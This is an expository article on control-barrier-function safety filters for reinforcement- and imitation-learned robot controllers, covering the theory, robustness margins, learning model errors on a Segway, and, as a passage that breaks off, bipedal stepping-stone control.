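# Barrier-function safety filters for reinforcement learning and imitation learning

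## Safe sets, barrier functions and the filter

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of a machine's state that is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Engineers use CBFs to build safety filters, which sit between a controller and the machine. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The controller can be a hand-tuned formula or a human pilot. Often it is a neural network, and then the filter has to work whatever the network outputs.

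Such a network implements a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring a higher numerical reward. In imitation learning, it learns from recordings to reproduce what an expert did. Neither method by itself keeps a robot out of dangerous states. A designer can attach a penalty to collisions, but the learner has to collide before the penalty has any effect. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* that trial and error can break safety constraints before the policy has converged. Even after training, a policy that maximises average reward may still crash on rare occasions if the reward for speed outweighs the penalty. A policy trained by imitation copies the expert well near the demonstrations, but small errors carry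 the robot into states the expert never visited, for which the policy has no training data.

A filter needs to account for where each action leads, because most dangerous actions do no immediate harm. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be unable to avoid leaving it.

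### The safe set and the barrier condition

That account comes from a model of the dynamics. Nearly all work on barrier functions uses a control-affine model,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state (positions, speeds, joint angles), u is the action, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) describes what the system does when the action is zero, and g(x) describes how the action pushes it. "Affine" means that u enters only linearly. Motor torques and forces usually do enter this way, so the model fits many robots and vehicles.

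The designer then picks a function h of the state and defines the safe set as all states where h(x) ≥ 0. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and in this literature a system is "safe" if and only if its safe set is forward invariant. Hsu and colleagues distinguish the safe set from the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure. For example, a drone flying too fast to avoid an obstacle satisfies the constraint until it collides, but it is already unsafe.

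Most of what follows uses the example of a robot that stands 0.5 m from a wall and controls its velocity directly. Let h be the distance to the wall and u the robot's speed towards it. Then ḣ, the rate of change of h, is −u.

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo showed when a set like h ≥ 0 is forward invariant for systems without inputs. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. This condition is a poor basis for designing a controller because it places no restriction on the interior. A robot could approach a wall at full speed and would then have to stop instantly at the boundary.

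The CBF condition spreads the restriction over the whole set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, which the literature calls an extended class-K function. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, which is 2 per second in the wall example. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does. Wabersich and colleagues call this effect "braking". At h = 0 the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

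A short calculation shows why h cannot cross zero. Take α(h) = αh and look at the quantity e^(αt)·h. Its rate of change is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), and the condition makes the bracket zero or more, so the quantity never decreases. Hence

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt),

and if h starts positive it stays positive for ever, though it may come as close to zero as you like. For a nonlinear α, a standard result on differential inequalities, the comparison lemma, leads to the same conclusion. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, build their theory directly on such a comparison and so dispense with the assumption about the gradient.

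A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. In symbols,

sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

L_f h and L_g h are Lie derivatives. The first is the rate at which h changes through the system's own drift, and the second is the change in h's rate of change per unit of action. *Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), explains that if h is a CBF with a non-vanishing gradient on the boundary, then any sufficiently smooth (locally Lipschitz) controller that satisfies the condition everywhere makes the safe set forward invariant. If the safe set is also closed and bounded, the condition is necessary too: whenever some controller can keep the system inside the set, h satisfies the CBF condition there for some α.

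Outside the safe set, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise. A system pushed out of the set by noise or a modelling error therefore moves back towards the boundary.

### The filter

For a known state, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. It cuts the space of actions in two and permits one side. The filter takes the nominal action, the one the policy proposes, and finds the nearest permitted one:

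minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, hence the name CBF-QP. Standard solvers handle it fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. With a single constraint and no limits on u, no solver is necessary. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, prove the closed form

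u = u_nom + max(0, η)·L_g h(x)ᵀ, with η = −[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_nom + α(h(x))] / ‖L_g h(x)‖²,

and η = 0 wherever L_g h(x) is zero. The square bracket measures how comfortably the nominal action meets the condition. If it is zero or positive, the filter passes the action unchanged. If it is negative, the filter moves the action in the direction that raises ḣ fastest, just far enough to bring the bracket to zero.

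Suppose the policy at 0.5 m proposes 3 m/s towards the wall. L_f h = 0 because the robot has no drift, and L_g h = −1. The bracket is 0 − 3 + 2 × 0.5 = −2, so η = 2 and the executed action is 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 m/s. Equivalently, the condition is u ≤ 2h, which limits the speed to 1 m/s at this distance. If the policy keeps proposing 3 m/s, the distance shrinks as 0.5·e^(−2t). The robot is about 7 cm from the wall after one second and 9 mm after two, and it never reaches the wall. If the policy had proposed 0.8 m/s at the start, or any speed away from the wall, the filter would not have changed the action.

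The constant in α sets how early the filter steps in. At 2 per second, the filter leaves a proposed velocity of 3 m/s unchanged until the robot is 1.5 m from the wall. At 10 per second, it does so until 0.3 m, but the robot would then have to slow down at 30 m/s², three times the acceleration of gravity. The model allows this because it treats velocity as directly controllable and sets no limit on acceleration.

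Real systems have several things to avoid, each with its own h and inequality. The definition in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) covers this case and requires that a single action satisfy all the inequalities at once. For example, a robot between two closing doors may have a valid barrier for each door but no action that satisfies both inequalities.

### Where the method came from

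The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where a barrier function adds a growing penalty near the edge of the permitted region. In the mid-2000s, researchers verifying computer-controlled systems borrowed it for barrier certificates, functions whose existence proves that a system, with its controller already in place, never reaches an unsafe set. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer adapted the certificate for designing controllers. They required only that some action exist that keeps the function from getting worse, and called the result a "control barrier function", the first use of the term. In present notation, their condition was ḣ ≥ 0 inside the safe set as well as on its boundary, which in the wall example would forbid any step towards the wall, however far away it was.

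The present form appeared in a 2014 conference paper on adaptive cruise control and then in a longer journal article, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016, in print 2017). The 2014 version used reciprocal barriers, functions such as 1/h that grow to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The article added zeroing barriers, which fall to zero at the boundary, and replaced ḣ ≥ 0 with ḣ ≥ −α(h). Zeroing barriers have since become the usual choice, partly because they remain meaningful outside the safe set, where reciprocal barriers are undefined.

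The second change was the use of a quadratic program. Earlier designs produced one fixed controller that was meant to be both safe and useful, and if the two aims conflicted there was no controller. In the cruise-control program, holding the driver's chosen speed is a soft requirement that the optimiser may relax for a penalty, while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead is a hard one. Once safety was a constraint, the objective could be anything, including staying close to the nominal action proposed by another controller, which makes the program a safety filter. This suits learned policies because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the nominal action was produced, so long as the executed action varies smoothly enough with the state.

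The proof does mention the model, though.

### When the model is slightly wrong

The filter computes ḣ from a nominal model, and the real ḣ differs. Write δ for the difference, the true rate minus the predicted one. Suppose that for the wall robot δ can be as large as 0.1 m/s in either direction, because a wheel slips or the floor tilts. The filter still enforces u ≤ 2h, so all that is certain about the real system is

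ḣ ≥ −2h − 0.1.

At h = 0, this allows h to keep falling at 0.1 m/s, so the original proof no longer holds. But at h = −0.05 m the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. The forward-invariant set is therefore h ≥ −0.05 m instead of h ≥ 0.

This is an instance of input-to-state safety (ISSf). A system is input-to-state safe if, for disturbances up to some size, it stays within an enlarged set h ≥ −γ(‖d‖), where ‖d‖ is the largest magnitude the disturbance reaches and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With no disturbance, the enlarged set is the original safe set, and a small disturbance causes only a small overshoot. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) applied the idea to control barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. For a linear α, the overshoot in their formula is the disturbance term divided by the rate, here 0.1/2 = 0.05 m.

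Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give a one-dimensional counterexample, ẋ = −x + x²u, with the safe set x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because x decays towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input at x = 2, the state diverges to infinity, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². Adding a feedback term of −x² to the controller keeps the state below 2.25 despite the disturbance.

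With a wall, even 5 cm of overshoot is a collision. The engineer can draw the line h = 0 five centimetres in front of the wall, or can tighten the condition by a margin. If the filter enforces −u ≥ −2h + 0.1, the margin cancels the worst error and h ≥ 0 is invariant again. At 0.5 m, the robot's speed limit drops from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s. The drawback is that when the model is right, the robot stops 5 cm earlier than it needs to.

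Alan and colleagues built a filter to keep a full-size class-8 tractor, driving without a trailer, at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, using a simplified model of the brakes. The filter worked in simulation, but on the road, when the vehicle in front braked harshly, the effects missing from the model were enough to make the truck violate the safe distance. After the team measured the discrepancy and added a margin derived from ISSf, the truck kept its distance in the same kind of test. The margin can also vary with h, so that it is largest near the boundary of the safe set and shrinks in the interior. In a pendulum simulation, a varying margin let the pendulum swing closer to the edge of the safe set than a constant margin with the same worst-case guarantee, so the filter interfered less.

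ISSf measures the disturbance as it appears in the dynamics of the full state (or of the input), which can make the bound needlessly loose. Suppose the wall robot also drifts sideways, parallel to the wall, at up to 1 m/s. The full disturbance now has a magnitude of about 1 m/s, and a bound that uses only this magnitude gives an overshoot of half a metre, even though the sideways drift does not change the distance to the wall. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, therefore introduced projection-to-state safety (PSSf), which has the same form but measures the disturbance only by its effect on h, called the projected disturbance δ. For the drifting robot, δ is still 0.1 m/s and the overshoot is still 5 cm. Because δ is a single number, it is also a convenient target for a learned correction to the model.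 If α is linear, reducing δ reduces the overshoot in proportion.

The error δ usually depends on the action, so its bound holds only for the range of actions the filter sends. The overshoot is a worst case. If the 0.1 m/s error comes from wheels that turn 10% faster than commanded, it disappears as the robot slows, and the robot never crosses the line, even though the bound allows it to reach −0.05 m.

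### When the robot controls acceleration

Few machines can set their velocity directly, because motors produce force, which produces acceleration. Suppose the wall robot now moves towards the wall at speed v and controls its acceleration a. If h is still the distance to the wall, then ḣ = −v, which does not depend on a. In the notation above, L_g h is zero everywhere, so the inequality in the CBF-QP does not contain u, and the filter cannot satisfy it by changing the action.

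The relative degree of h is the number of times you have to differentiate h before the action appears. It is 1 for direct velocity control, but 2 here because ḧ = −a. Ames and colleagues note in the 2019 tutorial that most safety constraints on robots have a relative degree above 1, since they concern positions while motors act on accelerations.

The exponential barrier function deals with this by applying the barrier condition twice. Define a second function

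ν = ḣ + p₁h.

If ν stays at zero or above, then ḣ ≥ −p₁h, which is the ordinary barrier condition and keeps h non-negative. To keep ν non-negative, require ν̇ ≥ −p₂ν. This inequality does contain the action, because ν̇ contains ḧ. Written out, it is

ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0,

which is again linear in a and fits straight into the quadratic program. For relative degree r the construction has r layers. The name comes from the lower bound on h, which is a combination of decaying exponentials. High-order barriers, which Zhao and colleagues review, work in the same way with a nonlinear α at each layer.

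With both constants at 2 per second, the robot's acceleration toward the wall must satisfy a ≤ 4h − 4v. At 0.5 m from the wall, the robot may hold a speed of 0.5 m/s, but if it is moving at 1 m/s it must brake at at least 2 m/s².

The safety argument holds only if both ν ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 at the start. Here, ν ≥ 0 means v ≤ 2h, or at most 1 m/s at half a metre. Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 m doing 3 m/s, with the policy still pushing towards the wall. The filter begins by braking at 10 m/s² and eases off as the speed drops, and the robot hits the wall a quarter of a second later at about 1.2 m/s. Steady braking at 9 m/s² would have stopped it just in time. The filter satisfied its inequality throughout, but the robot had started outside the set in which the inequality implies safety.

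### When braking has a limit

Nothing so far has restricted the size of a. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If it is still travelling at 10 m/s five metres from the obstacle, the distance is positive but no available action will prevent the crash. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier for this car.

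An exponential barrier does not help if it ignores the car's braking limit. With both constants at 2, the rule a ≤ 4h − 4v lets the car coast when it is 10 m away at 10 m/s, although it needs full braking from that moment to avoid the obstacle. The rule later requires braking of up to about 7.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The quadratic program, with the limit included, then has no solution. Implementations often add a slack variable, which permits violations of the barrier condition at a penalty, so that the solver always returns something. The car then brakes as hard as it can but still hits the obstacle.

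A valid barrier has to take the limit into account. Ames and colleagues describe a general recipe in the tutorial: choose a fixed evasive manoeuvre, imagine starting it now, and let h be the smallest clearance that would occur along the way. For the car the manoeuvre is full braking, and the smallest clearance is the distance left once it has stopped,

h = D − v²/(2b),

with D the distance to the obstacle and b = 5 m/s². This h contains the speed, so its first derivative contains the action and the relative degree is back to 1. Under full braking ḣ is exactly zero, because the car uses up distance at the same rate as it reduces the distance it needs. Full braking therefore always satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh while h ≥ 0, and the quadratic program always has a solution within the limits. At 10 m/s, with α at 2 per second, the filter permits no further acceleration at 15 m from the obstacle, requires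 braking at 3 m/s² at 12 m, and uses the full 5 m/s² at 10 m.

For this car, h ≥ 0 describes the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which a crash is avoidable. A valid barrier can certify at most this set, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), and many certify much less. A cautious manoeuvre produces a small set, and for most machines the smallest clearance has no simple formula, so finding a good barrier under input limits is itself a research problem.

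### When the controller works in time steps

A digital controller picks an action, holds it for a fraction of a second and then picks again. In the version with direct velocity control, holding 1 m/s for 0.1 s moves the robot from 0.5 m to 0.4 m, which is harmless. Holding it for 0.6 s puts the robot 10 cm past the wall, even though the action satisfied ḣ ≥ −2h at the instant the filter chose it.

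The discrete-time barrier condition compares h at successive steps and leaves derivatives out:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

where γ is now a plain number. Applying it k times gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k·h(x_0), so h never turns negative at a step. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.2, the wall robot may go from 0.5 m to 0.4 m and no closer, which is again 1 m/s. At γ = 1 the condition only requires the next state to be in the safe set.

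In discrete time, the filter's optimisation may not be a quadratic program, because h of the next state is generally a nonlinear function of the action. It remains one for the wall because distance to the wall is linear in position, but distance to a round pillar is not. Hsu and colleagues also caution that anyone who reasons in discrete time has to make sure the system is safe between steps. A robot at 3 m/s covers 30 cm in a tenth of a second, so it can pass through a 10 cm post while being clear of it at every step. A state that moves in jumps can likewise leave a set without ever being on its boundary, which is why Nagumo's theorem has no general discrete-time counterpart, as Wabersich and colleagues note.

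### Reachability-based and predictive filters

Barrier functions are one of three main ways to build a safety filter, and all three rely on forward invariance. Reachability-based filters compute the maximal safe set by solving an optimal-control problem, usually on a grid of states. They are the least restrictive of the three, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In their basic form, they also leave the policy's actions unchanged until the state reaches the set's boundary, then switch abruptly to a safe controller, which can make the action chatter. Predictive filters move the computation from design time to run time, so they store no large safe set. At every step they search for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action and ends, some steps ahead, in a small set already known to be safe. If no such plan exists, they look for the nearest action that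 has one.

Wabersich and colleagues tested all three on one simulated pendulum with limited torque, feeding it six seconds of deliberately bad commands. The reachability computation took about a minute on a laptop and gave a large safe set. The barrier filter removed the chatter but had a notably smaller set. A predictive filter that looked 20 steps ahead interfered least of the three but needed several orders of magnitude more computation. When it looked only two steps ahead, it did worse than the barrier filter. The differences between the methods were modest compared with the gap to an idealised filter that had access to every future command. The idealised filter overrode the commands for less than two seconds at the start and passed the rest unchanged. A CBF-QP cannot do this because it makes the smallest correction at each instant, and these corrections can add up to a large total.

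## Learning the model error that affects the barrier

An engineer can measure the model error on the real machine and correct for it, instead of covering it with a margin. The filter uses the model only to compute ḣ, so Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn only the error in ḣ. Learning the full dynamics would require predicting the rate of change of every state variable.

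Learning only the error in ḣ makes the problem much smaller. With n state variables and m action components, the error in the full dynamics consists of n + nm unknown functions of the state, while the error in ḣ consists of 1 + m, however large n is. The idea came from earlier work on control Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from a target and have to shrink over time. In *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019) cut the number of learned components for a simulated Segway from four to two. However, the correction is specific to one h, so it no longer applies if the engineer changes the safe set, whereas a corrected model of the full dynamics would still apply.

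### Splitting the error in two

Write f̂ and ĝ for the nominal model's versions of f and g. Adding and subtracting them in the true dynamics gives

ẋ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [g(x) − ĝ(x)]u.

By the chain rule, ḣ is the gradient of h times ẋ, so

ḣ = ∇h·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + b(x) + a(x)·u,

where b(x) = ∇h·(f(x) − f̂(x)) and a(x) = ∇h·(g(x) − ĝ(x)). The first term is the rate that the nominal model predicts. The rest is the projected disturbance δ. Its part b(x) is the error that remains when the action is zero, and a(x) is the error in the effect of each unit of action.

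Suppose the wall robot's wheels turn 10% faster than commanded and the floor slopes, so the robot drifts towards the wall at 0.05 m/s. The model predicts ḣ = −u, but the true rate is ḣ = −1.1u − 0.05, so a = −0.1 and b = −0.05 m/s. A filter that accounts for both errors enforces 1.1u + 0.05 ≤ 2h. At half a metre from the wall, it allows up to 0.86 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

With separate estimators â(x) and b̂(x), the corrected condition stays linear in the action u. A single neural network that takes x and u together could fit the same error, but its output would generally be nonlinear in u, so the filter would no longer be a quadratic program.

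### The episodic algorithm

Taylor and colleagues' algorithm, DaCBarF (Dataset Aggregation for Control Barrier Functions), starts with an ordinary CBF-QP built on the nominal model. Each round begins with an episode on the real system or a simulator used in its place. The algorithm records the states and executed actions, evaluates h at each recorded state, and numerically differentiates these values to estimate the true ḣ.

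Differentiation amplifies sensor noise. If two readings of h taken 10 ms apart are each wrong by 1 mm, the computed rate can be off by 0.2 m/s. At ordinary speeds, this is more than the model error in the example above.

The new data then join the data from all earlier episodes, and the algorithm fits â and b̂ so that

∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + b̂(x) + â(x)·u

matches the measured ḣ as closely as possible on average. No sensor measures a or b separately. The only training signal is their combined effect at the action the system actually took.

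The fitted estimators go into the constraint of the CBF-QP. The algorithm does not hand control to this new filter at once, because the new filter may steer the system into states where no one has checked the estimators. It executes a weighted average,

(1 − w) × (old filter's action) + w × (new filter's action),

and then the next episode begins. The designer chooses the trust weights w by judgement, and they never decrease from one episode to the next.

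Since the barrier condition is linear in the action, a blended action's margin on it is the weighted average of the two actions' margins. If the old action breaks the true condition by 0.1 m/s and the new one just meets it, a weight of 0.3 on the new action leaves a violation of 0.07 m/s. Early episodes therefore run with a filter nearly as faulty as the original, and nothing in the algorithm keeps the system inside the safe set while it collects data.

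The aggregation step comes from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm designed to counter the drift of imitation policies into unfamiliar states. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything. Fitting a and b only once has a similar weakness, because the system visits new states when the filter uses a new correction. DaCBarF needs no expert, since its labels are measured rates of change. It also trains no policy, because the quadratic program computes the executed action. DaCBarF has no convergence proof, and Taylor and colleagues left such guarantees to future work in the Lyapunov paper.

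### The Segway experiments

The test machine was a modified Ninebot Segway, a two-wheeled platform that falls over unless its motor keeps correcting it. The state in the planar model consists of position, velocity, pitch angle θ and pitch rate θ̇. The action is a percentage of the battery voltage, and the nominal action came from a hand-tuned feedback controller.

In simulation the barrier was

h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − cθ̇²),

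where θ_e is the balanced angle, θ_max the largest permitted tilt and c a constant that sets how much the pitch rate counts. The safe set is an ellipse around the balanced position. The experimenters changed the mass and electrical parameters of the simulated machine by up to 15% without telling the filter. With the nominal model alone, h fell below zero twice in the plotted run. They then ran 10 episodes from varied starting states, fitted two neural networks with one hidden layer of 200 nodes each, and raised the trust weight linearly. After that, h stayed above zero.

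In the simpler hardware test, the Segway followed a set velocity profile, and the barrier limited only the pitch rate, h = ½(1 − cθ̇²). The value of h dropped below zero once under the nominal filter and never with the learned correction. The team ran three episodes without any learned terms, trained the networks on the data, and switched to the new filter with a weight of 1 to get a visible change. The hardware run therefore tested one round of supervised learning, on the same velocity profile that had supplied the data, and not the loop of repeated fitting and blending. The barrier was also undemanding, since even a Segway lying motionless on its side has zero pitch rate and so reaches the maximum, h = ½.

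Taylor and colleagues plot one run before learning and one after in each setting, and they give no violation rate over repeated runs. The plotted runs show that the correction can remove a violation, but not how reliably it does so. The team tested the Lyapunov version somewhat more broadly, though only in simulation. They repeated the whole 20-episode procedure 10 times, and the final controllers tracked the desired angle with little variation.

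### When the barrier itself is wrong

Learning a and b corrects the filter's estimate of ḣ but does not change h. The method therefore assumes that a valid CBF for the nominal model is also valid for the true system, so that a safe action exists and the filter only has to find it. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes this assumption as standard in work of this kind.

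If actions have no limit, the assumption is mild. A large enough action satisfies the condition wherever the action affects ḣ, so the assumption can fail only where the model predicts an effect and the true system has none, as when a car's brakes do nothing on ice. Taylor and colleagues argue that the assumption holds if the true system has the same relative degree as the model, which it does if it has the same actuation capability.

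Real actuators have limits, so an ordinary parameter error is enough to break the assumption. For the car in the previous section, h = D − v²/(2b), with an assumed braking limit b of 5 m/s². Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s and 10 m from the obstacle, h is zero, so the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0. Full braking gives ḣ = −10 + 10 × 4/5 = −2 m/s. No available action satisfies the condition, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Even with a perfect estimate of the error, the quadratic program would have no solution, so the remedy is to redefine h with the true braking limit.

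The Segway's motor voltage can't exceed the battery voltage. When the state is on the edge of the ellipse and the Segway is tipping further from balance, the barrier condition requires an angular acceleration back towards balance of at least |θ − θ_e|/c. Whether the real motor can produce this against gravity depends on the parameters that the experiment perturbed. The theory assumes that the action can be any real number, so it doesn't account for this limit.

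### Why the data may not separate a from b

Suppose the wall robot's wheels run 10% fast and the floor is level, so the truth is a = −0.1 and b = 0. The policy always pushes towards the wall and the filter always holds it to u = 2h. Every recorded action is then a fixed function of the state, and every recorded error is −0.1 × 2h = −0.2h. Any pair of functions with

b(x) + 2h·a(x) = −0.2h

fits these data perfectly. Three such pairs look like this at h = 0.5 m, where the recorded action is 1 m/s:

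| Fit | a | b at 0.5 m | Predicted ḣ at 1 m/s | Predicted ḣ at 3 m/s | Speeds the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | −0.1 | 0 | −1.1 | −3.3 | up to 0.91 m/s |
| All error in b | 0 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −3.1 | up to 0.90 m/s |
| Wrong sign | +1.5 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 m/s and above |

All three fits have zero training error. The middle one is wrong but harmless. In the last one, the learned a outweighs the nominal effect of −1, so the corrected model predicts that driving faster towards the wall slows the loss of distance. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, the filter passes it, and the robot hits the wall about 0.15 s later.

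Suppose the robot also tries 0.5 m/s at the same distance, and the measured error is −0.05 m/s. Then a + b = −0.1 and 0.5a + b = −0.05, so a = −0.1 and b = 0. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. With m action components, the data must include m + 1 actions that form linearly independent vectors when a 1 is appended to each. These observations confine a and b to a bounded set at every state, but the set is small only near the states where the actions were taken.

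A CBF-QP tends to produce data with too little variety in the actions to split the model error correctly. With one motor and one barrier, an intervening filter picks the action that turns the inequality into an equality, so the state alone determines the action, whatever the policy proposed. On the Segway, a fixed filter therefore records only one action for any given state in which it intervenes. Blending in new filters over several episodes adds some variety, but the three hardware episodes all used the same filter. A wrong split does little harm as long as the new filter's actions stay close to the recorded ones, which may be why the hardware test succeeded.

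The usual remedy is to add random noise to the actions, which control engineers call persistent excitation. In the Lyapunov experiments, the noise was up to 20% of the controller's action for the first 10 episodes and then faded to zero. DaCBarF as published has no such step. Small amounts of noise may not be enough. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) found that a quadrotor model fitted to weakly excited data had the wrong sign for one of the four motors. Random actions are also dangerous on some machines, such as walking robots, so *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) learns δ as a whole instead.

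### What the remaining error does to the guarantee

The learned correction is never exact. After learning, the projected disturbance is

δ = [b(x) − b̂(x)] + [a(x) − â(x)]·u,

with u the action of the new filter. The projection-to-state safety (PSSf) theorem of Taylor and colleagues applies to this remainder: if |δ| never exceeds a bound δ̄ and α is linear, the system stays in the set h ≥ −δ̄/α. The theorem also requires that the estimators leave the filter with at least one action that satisfies the corrected condition. A fit in which â cancels the nominal effect of the action could violate this.

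The bound depends on the largest error, but training reduces the average error. Suppose the estimators are off by 0.01 m/s in 99% of states and by 0.5 m/s in the rest. The average error is only about 0.015 m/s, but with α at 2 per second, the bound allows an overshoot of up to 25 cm. An error measured under the old filter also doesn't bound the error under the new one, because the new filter sends different actions.

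Taylor and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two more Segway tests. In the first, a simulation with input delay and sensor noise, the Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point, and the filter computed h at every step by simulating a backup controller. In the second, on hardware, the barrier was an ellipse in pitch and pitch rate, and the desired motion would quickly have tipped the Segway over without a filter. After the training episodes, they ran the Segway again with the learned filter and computed δ along that run with and without the learned terms. The learned terms reduced the largest δ in both tests, which raised the lower bound on h.

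These bounds cover only the largest error along one completed run, but the theorem needs a δ̄ that holds in every state the system might reach. On the next run, the Segway may pass through a state where the networks' error is much larger. The paper leaves methods for quantifying the worst-case error to future work.

### Bounding the error

Bounding the error in states that the system has not visited requires an assumption about how fast the error can change. *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019) assumes a known limit on how much the model error can vary between nearby states. Each measurement then rules out some pairs (a, b) at every other state, and it rules out more of them at states closer to the measured one. The remaining pairs are certain to include the true one.

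The 2020 paper on actuation uncertainty builds a filter that looks for an action satisfying the barrier condition for every surviving pair, rather than for a single fit. In the wall example, the filter would have to allow for the wrong-sign fit until a measurement excluded it. Where the drift alone breaks the condition, the filter has no solution if the data can't rule out that the action has no effect. Taylor and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated pendulum whose motor lost up to three quarters of its effect near the upright position. The nominal filter failed, while the robust one kept the pendulum safe. Data with only two torque values worked almost as well as data with six, as the m + 1 rule would suggest for a single motor. But the team took measurements on a fine grid of states, which is rarely possible on a real machine that can fall over.

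Castañeda and colleagues also address safety during data collection. They learn the same scalar error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and the filter enforces the barrier condition for a pessimistic value within that uncertainty. In a poorly tested direction, the uncertainty grows with the size of the action, so a stronger action, such as harder braking, may not help. The algorithm therefore maintains a reliable estimate of the effect of at least one safe direction at all times. In their cruise-control example, it tests the car's response to braking while the vehicle ahead is still far away. With high probability, the method guarantees safety at all times, even in regions without earlier data. This guarantee assumes a limit on how complicated the error function is and a barrier that is valid for the true car. They tested the method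 only in a numerical simulation.

More recent work has tested error bounds on hardware. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) retrains a neural network twice a second during flight and uses conformal prediction to bound its next prediction error by a high quantile of its recent ones. The filter runs at 100 Hz and tightens the barrier condition by this bound, so it is cautious at first and becomes less so as the predictions improve. A 38 g quadrotor with this filter flew a figure eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The guarantee is again probabilistic and depends on smoothness assumptions.

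Pan and colleagues learn the error in the full dynamics, so the correction can be reused for other barriers. They assume that this error depends only on the state and on time, so a(x) is zero and there is no ambiguity between a and b. This assumption is reasonable for wind, but it doesn't fit a payload, which is one of the disturbances they give as motivation, because extra mass reduces the acceleration from each unit of thrust.

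## Learning to place the feet of a walking robot

On a walking robot, a(x) is not zero, because errors in the measured masses and inertias of the limbs change how strongly each motor torque accelerates the feet. In 2021, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues dealt with such errors on a two-legged robot that had to step on narrow stones. They call their study the first experimental demonstration of control barrier functions for safety-critical control on a bipedal robot.

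### The stepping-stone problem

A robot on stepping stones has to put each foot on a small, separate foothold. A slow robot can keep its weight over the supporting foot and pause whenever the other foot is off target. AMBER-3M, the robot in this study, has to keep stepping to stay up, because its feet are points without ankle motors and it pivots freely about the foot it stands on. The robot is planar, 137 cm tall and weighs 22 kg. It has five links (a torso, two thighs and two shins), and four motors drive its hips and knees.

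Foot placement and balance therefore depend on each other. The length of each step affects the robot's momentum at the start of the next, and on some rows of stones the robot would fall even if every foot landed perfectly. For the simulated test, the team first generated a row that the robot could cross.

An ordinary feedback controller, not a learned policy, supplies the nominal action, which pulls the four motorised joints towards a reference gait. A phase variable τ, running from 0 at the start of a step to 1 at the end, sets the position within the gait. Because τ depends on how far forward the hip has moved, not on time, the reference slows down when the robot does.

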